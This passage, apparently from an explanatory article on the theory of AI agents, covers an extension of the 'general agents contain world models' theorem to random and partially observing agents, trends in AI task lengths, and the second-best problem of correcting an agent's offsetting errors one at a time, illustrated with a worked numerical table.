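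*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate while revealing nothing about P. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that do not randomize. In these bets, the agent chooses between one success and a run of failures. With the faulty lock, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success (30%), but one success to four failures in a row (24%). These two choices place P between about 0.28 and 0.32. With such bets, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

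The extended theorem also covers environments that the agent cannot fully observe, even those where every state looks the same to it. In that case, after its first action, the agent can do no better than move at random until the required events have happened. Because the goals refer to the hidden states, it can achieve one without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if goals refer only to what the agent observes, or if the agent loses something by taking longer. Most real tasks have both features, so the extension is weaker support for claims about deployed systems than it appears.

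The implications for strong AI depend on how closely real tasks resemble the theorem's goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that no training method can produce a general agent without also teaching it a model of the world, so building such an agent is at least as hard as learning the model. In a field too unpredictable to model, no agent could offer their guarantee for long tasks. Levine reports that by May 2026 AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person about sixteen hours, and that this task length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The newest systems therefore probably encode a good deal about how software behaves. But success on half of a set of benchmark tasks does not guarantee competence at every goal of a given depth, and in real environments some mistakes cannot be undone.

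### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Correcting a system's departures from the ideal one by one can make its decisions worse. Suppose a project costs 4 and later pays 10 with probability 0.5. Its expected payoff is 5, so an ideal agent that does not discount the future accepts it. A second agent makes two mistakes: it believes the probability is 0.8, and it multiplies later payoffs by 0.6. It values the payoff at 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.8 and also accepts. If somebody corrects only its optimism, the value falls to 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3, and the agent wrongly declines.

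The same agents would also face projects with other costs.

| Agent | Value it puts on the payoff | Costs at which it chooses wrongly | Average loss if the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5 | None | 0 |
| Both mistakes | 4.8 | 4.8 to 5 | 0.002 |
| Optimism corrected | 3 | 3 to 5 | 0.2 |
| Discounting corrected | 8 | 5 to 8 | 0.45 |

Correcting either mistake alone makes the average loss at least a hundred times as large. Economists call this the problem of the second best, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. They showed that if an economy cannot meet one condition for an optimum, meeting the others may no longer be desirable.

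Consistency can have the same effect. In Camara's model, satisfying the axioms can leave an agent far short of its original goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to expect advanced AI systems to satisfy the axioms.

Language models may contain errors that offset each other. In four-in-a-row, for example, ignoring distant positions may help a model that often loses track of the board. Training it to give those positions more weight, without also improving how well it tracks the board, could make it play worse.

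Partial corrections are safer when the errors push in the same direction. If the second agent had believed the probability was 0.3, it would have valued the payoff at 1.8, and correcting either its pessimism or its discounting would have raised the value to 3, closer to the true 5. Improving a limited agent by making it more like the ideal therefore requires knowing which way each error pushes, or measuring whether the agent's results improve.
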